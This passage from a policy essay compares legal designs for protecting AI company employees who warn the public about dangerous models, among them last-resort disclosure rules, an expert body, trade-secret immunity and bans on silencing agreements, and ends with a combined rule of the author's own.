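
The main risk is that the company also decides whether someone has respected those limits. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes such a dispute between OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed that autumn. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate cannot settle the dispute if only OpenAI can interpret the promise.

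A company's promise to protect employees who warn the public would be more credible if the company wrote it into employment contracts and let an outside arbitrator settle disputes. But no employer has to do this, and the least careful companies are probably the least likely to volunteer.

### A last-resort rule with a deadline

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, propose adding a last-resort rule to S. 1792. An employee could go public if at least one of these conditions held:

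1. They had reported the problem inside the company or to an outside authority, and nobody had taken "adequate action" within a "reasonable period".
2. They reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
3. They reasonably believed that reporting through the usual channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

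The researcher would very likely meet the first condition and perhaps the second. But "adequate action" is a weak point in the draft, because a company could point to any cosmetic step as proof that it had met the standard. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond" from S. 1792 for the same reason, and because nobody knows what an appropriate response is.

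A fixed deadline would reduce this problem, though Gitau and colleagues do not propose one. If the deadline ran from the researcher's report to the attorney general, she could have gone public on 12 March with a 30-day deadline and on 11 May with a 90-day one. A 180-day deadline would have made her wait until 9 August, more than six weeks after the release.

Both sides could abuse a deadline. A manager could reply on day 89 that the company was looking into the matter, so the law would need to specify whether such a reply stops the waiting period. An employee could file a vague complaint just to start the waiting period. Britain's rule deals with vague complaints fairly well by requiring the earlier report to contain substantially the same information as the public one.

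Strict formalities would create a different problem. Jones says a Florida appeals court ruled against her because she had not completed the paperwork before her employer fired her. A last-resort rule should therefore accept any clear written report, including an email to a manager.

The third condition may be too generous. Many AI employees expect some retaliation for reporting internally and could therefore skip the usual channels. The EU's version is narrower because it covers only the risk of retaliation for reporting to the authority.

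The proposal also sets few limits on what an employee may reveal. It excludes classified information, but the attack method in this case is not classified. S. 1792 requires a "lawful act", and a court might decide that publishing the method was not one, but Congress should not rely on courts to reach that conclusion.

### Protecting the warning whatever its audience

Some reformers would make protection depend on what an employee says, regardless of whom they tell. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning*, published in Politics and Rights Review in November 2026, argued for this approach and criticised US law for punishing workers who report to the wrong audience.

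An older version of the idea comes from Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that has helped more than 6,000 whistleblowers since 1977. In *Testimony of Thomas Devine* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that whistleblower laws should have "no loopholes for form, context or audience". He allowed exceptions when a statute specifically prohibits releasing the information or when its release would make the organisation liable for breaking a confidentiality commitment. In those cases, employees could tell only the organisation's leaders or designated law enforcement or legislative offices.

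This would protect the researcher's spoken account without a waiting period. It would also help employees who pick the wrong government office. The researcher's confidentiality agreement would not defeat her claim, because Devine also wanted to ban agreements that override whistleblower rights.

His exception could still undo much of the rule. A company that had promised a testing partner to keep all results confidential could argue that any disclosure of them would make it liable to the partner. Companies might then make more of these promises. If no statute or promise to a third party covered the attack method, the exception might also fail to stop the researcher from publishing it.

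Devine's list of best practices is weak evidence that many laws already work this way. It includes Sarbanes-Oxley, although the Ninth Circuit had ruled three years earlier that this law did not protect leaks to the media. It also includes Britain's section 43G, which sets several conditions for going to the press.

A rule that protected disclosure to anyone would be easy to abuse, since an employee could give a test report to a rival company or a foreign government and call it a warning. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 is sensible to protect reports of danger only when they go to officials or people inside the company, though they note that this leaves out the media "for better or worse." A compromise would protect disclosures to the public and to anyone who could plausibly reduce the danger, but not to competitors.

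Lawmakers could also protect disclosures based on their expected effect. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make AI development safer if the US government took it over. One suggestion is to broaden the whistleblower law for government contractors to cover anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

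This test would distinguish quite well between the researcher's options. Telling people that the model is dangerous might delay its release, while publishing the attack method would probably help criminals. But security researchers sometimes publish an attack because they think this will force companies to fix the weakness, and a court might struggle to call that belief unreasonable.

### An expert body between government and press

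The signatories of the 2024 letter proposed an independent expert organisation but did not say what it should do with a warning. It could check the warning and publish its findings, though this is the author's own extension of their idea.

The researcher could give this body everything, including the attack method, because the experts would need it to judge whether the test was sound. The experts would ask the company for its response and then, within perhaps 30 days, publish a short statement that the model had failed a serious cyberattack test, without details that could help an attacker. Readers could trust this statement more than an anonymous quotation, and the company could not easily dismiss it as a misunderstanding.

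Hastings-Woodhouse suggests two features for a channel inside a government project, and both would suit such a body. The channel should be required to resolve concerns as well as receive them, and a surrogate should speak for the person who raised the concern so that they can stay anonymous.

The body would be an attractive target for hackers because it would hold information about many companies' unpublished weaknesses. If the companies paid for it or could withdraw its access to their models, they might influence its findings. If the experts decided the model was safe enough, a researcher who disagreed would need another rule to protect her if she went to the press.

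Employees could safely report to the new body only if Congress also added it to the recipients allowed under S. 1792 and the federal trade-secret immunity. LawAI prefers a designated government office, which would fit existing law more easily, but officials can be slow to publish a warning that embarrasses the government or an important company.

### A trade-secret immunity for public warnings

The author also suggests extending the federal trade-secret immunity, which covers confidential reports, to some public warnings. No prominent group seems to have proposed this.

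The extension could cover a public statement that reveals only as much of a secret as people need to understand a substantial and specific danger. It would exclude model weights, source code, training methods and anything that would help someone carry out an attack. The employee would first have to give the same information to an official.

The researcher hardly needs this immunity for her spoken account, which probably contains no trade secret. It would help her more with the internal report. She could safely publish the score and a plain description of the test, but probably not the exact test questions or the design of the simulated network.

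A competitor could abuse the immunity by encouraging a rival's employee to publish the rival's results as a safety warning. The requirement to tell an official first would make this harder to hide. A company could also still sue an honest employee and argue about whether each figure was necessary. The immunity would be of little use on its own, because the company could still dismiss the researcher or sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

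### A ban on silencing agreements

Sayidali and colleagues want a ban on silencing agreements, and Gitau and colleagues have drafted wording for one. The draft would apply to any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected disclosure, whether or not the company ever enforced it. Devine noted in 2014 that Congress had included such a ban, called an anti-gag provision, in its spending laws every year since 1988.

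This design helps employees who have not yet decided whether to speak. But it would not protect the researcher for talking to the reporter unless another part of the law made that conversation a protected disclosure.

The size of the penalty would also matter. LawAI reports that California can fine a company only $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine for retaliation of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be up to $5 million for the same company. If Congress applied that fine to silencing agreements, it would need to say whether each signed copy counted as a separate violation. If each did, 100 copies could cost a company a whole year's revenue.

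Companies might respond by weakening their confidentiality agreements so much that they struggle to protect real trade secrets. Congress could reduce this risk by publishing a model clause that companies could safely copy.

### Rewards for people who go to the press first

Schepis proposes rewarding whistleblowers who go to the media first and later cooperate with the SEC. This would help sources who had never heard of the official channels, but it might also encourage people to exaggerate, or to sell a story to the press before checking it. Paying only for information that led to a successful case would limit this.

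A more basic flaw is that rewards would not be available for warnings about lawful dangers. If the researcher's employer has broken no law, it will pay no penalty that the SEC could share with her. She could also still be fired or sued.

Gitau and colleagues suggest that a court could make the company release a whistleblower's unvested shares early as part of the remedy for retaliation. This would not depend on a penalty for the danger the employee warned about. They cite self-reported figures that put the median engineer's pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. At that level, two years of early vesting would be worth roughly $490,000 to $635,000. But only employees who won a retaliation case would receive it.

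### Combining the designs

The table shows which threats each design would remove if the researcher went to the press. For the expert body, it instead assumes that she speaks only to that body and that Congress has added the body to the relevant laws.

| Design | Stops dismissal? | Stops a claim under the confidentiality agreement? | Stops a trade-secret claim? | Keeps the attack method private? |
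|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Only if she can enforce the promise | Yes, if the company gives up the claim | Yes, if the company consents | If the promise requires it |
| Last-resort rule | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | Not clearly |
| Protection whatever the audience | Yes | Yes, under Devine's version | Uncertain | Not reliably |
| Expert body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone hacks it |
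| Trade-secret immunity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on silencing agreements | No | Only if the law protects press disclosures | No | No |
| Rewards | No | No | No | No |

A combination could cover more of these threats. The following rule is the author's own, assembled from the proposals above and the European and British laws. It would protect an employee who met three conditions:

1. They reasonably believe that the information shows a substantial and specific danger to the public, or that the company has misled the public about one.
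2. They have given the same information in writing to a government office or a recognised expert body and waited 60 days, unless they reasonably believe that the harm will come sooner.
3. They reveal no more than people need to understand the danger, and nothing that would help someone cause it.

The company could not then dismiss them, sue them under a confidentiality agreement or trade-secret law, or exclude them from share sales. If the office replied that it saw no danger, the employee could still go public but would have to give the reporter the reply. The reply would make it harder to show that the employee's belief was reasonable, and readers would know that officials disagreed.

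The researcher could have given her spoken account on 11 April. She could also have handed over the internal report with the details of the simulated network removed, but she could not have handed over the attack method. Removing all her protection because she misjudged one page would be harsh. A court could instead make her pay for any harm that page caused while still forbidding the company to dismiss her. Someone who knowingly published a working attack would lose the protection entirely.

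This rule would be harder to pass than S. 1792, because companies would have to accept public disclosure of some confidential information. It would also leave employees to judge which details are dangerous, though the expert body could advise them before they spoke to anyone else.

The rule would also do too little for a researcher whose work visa depends on the company, because she might have to leave the country long before a court gave her the job back. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their complaint is pending, if they can credibly show that retaliation has put their immigration status at risk.
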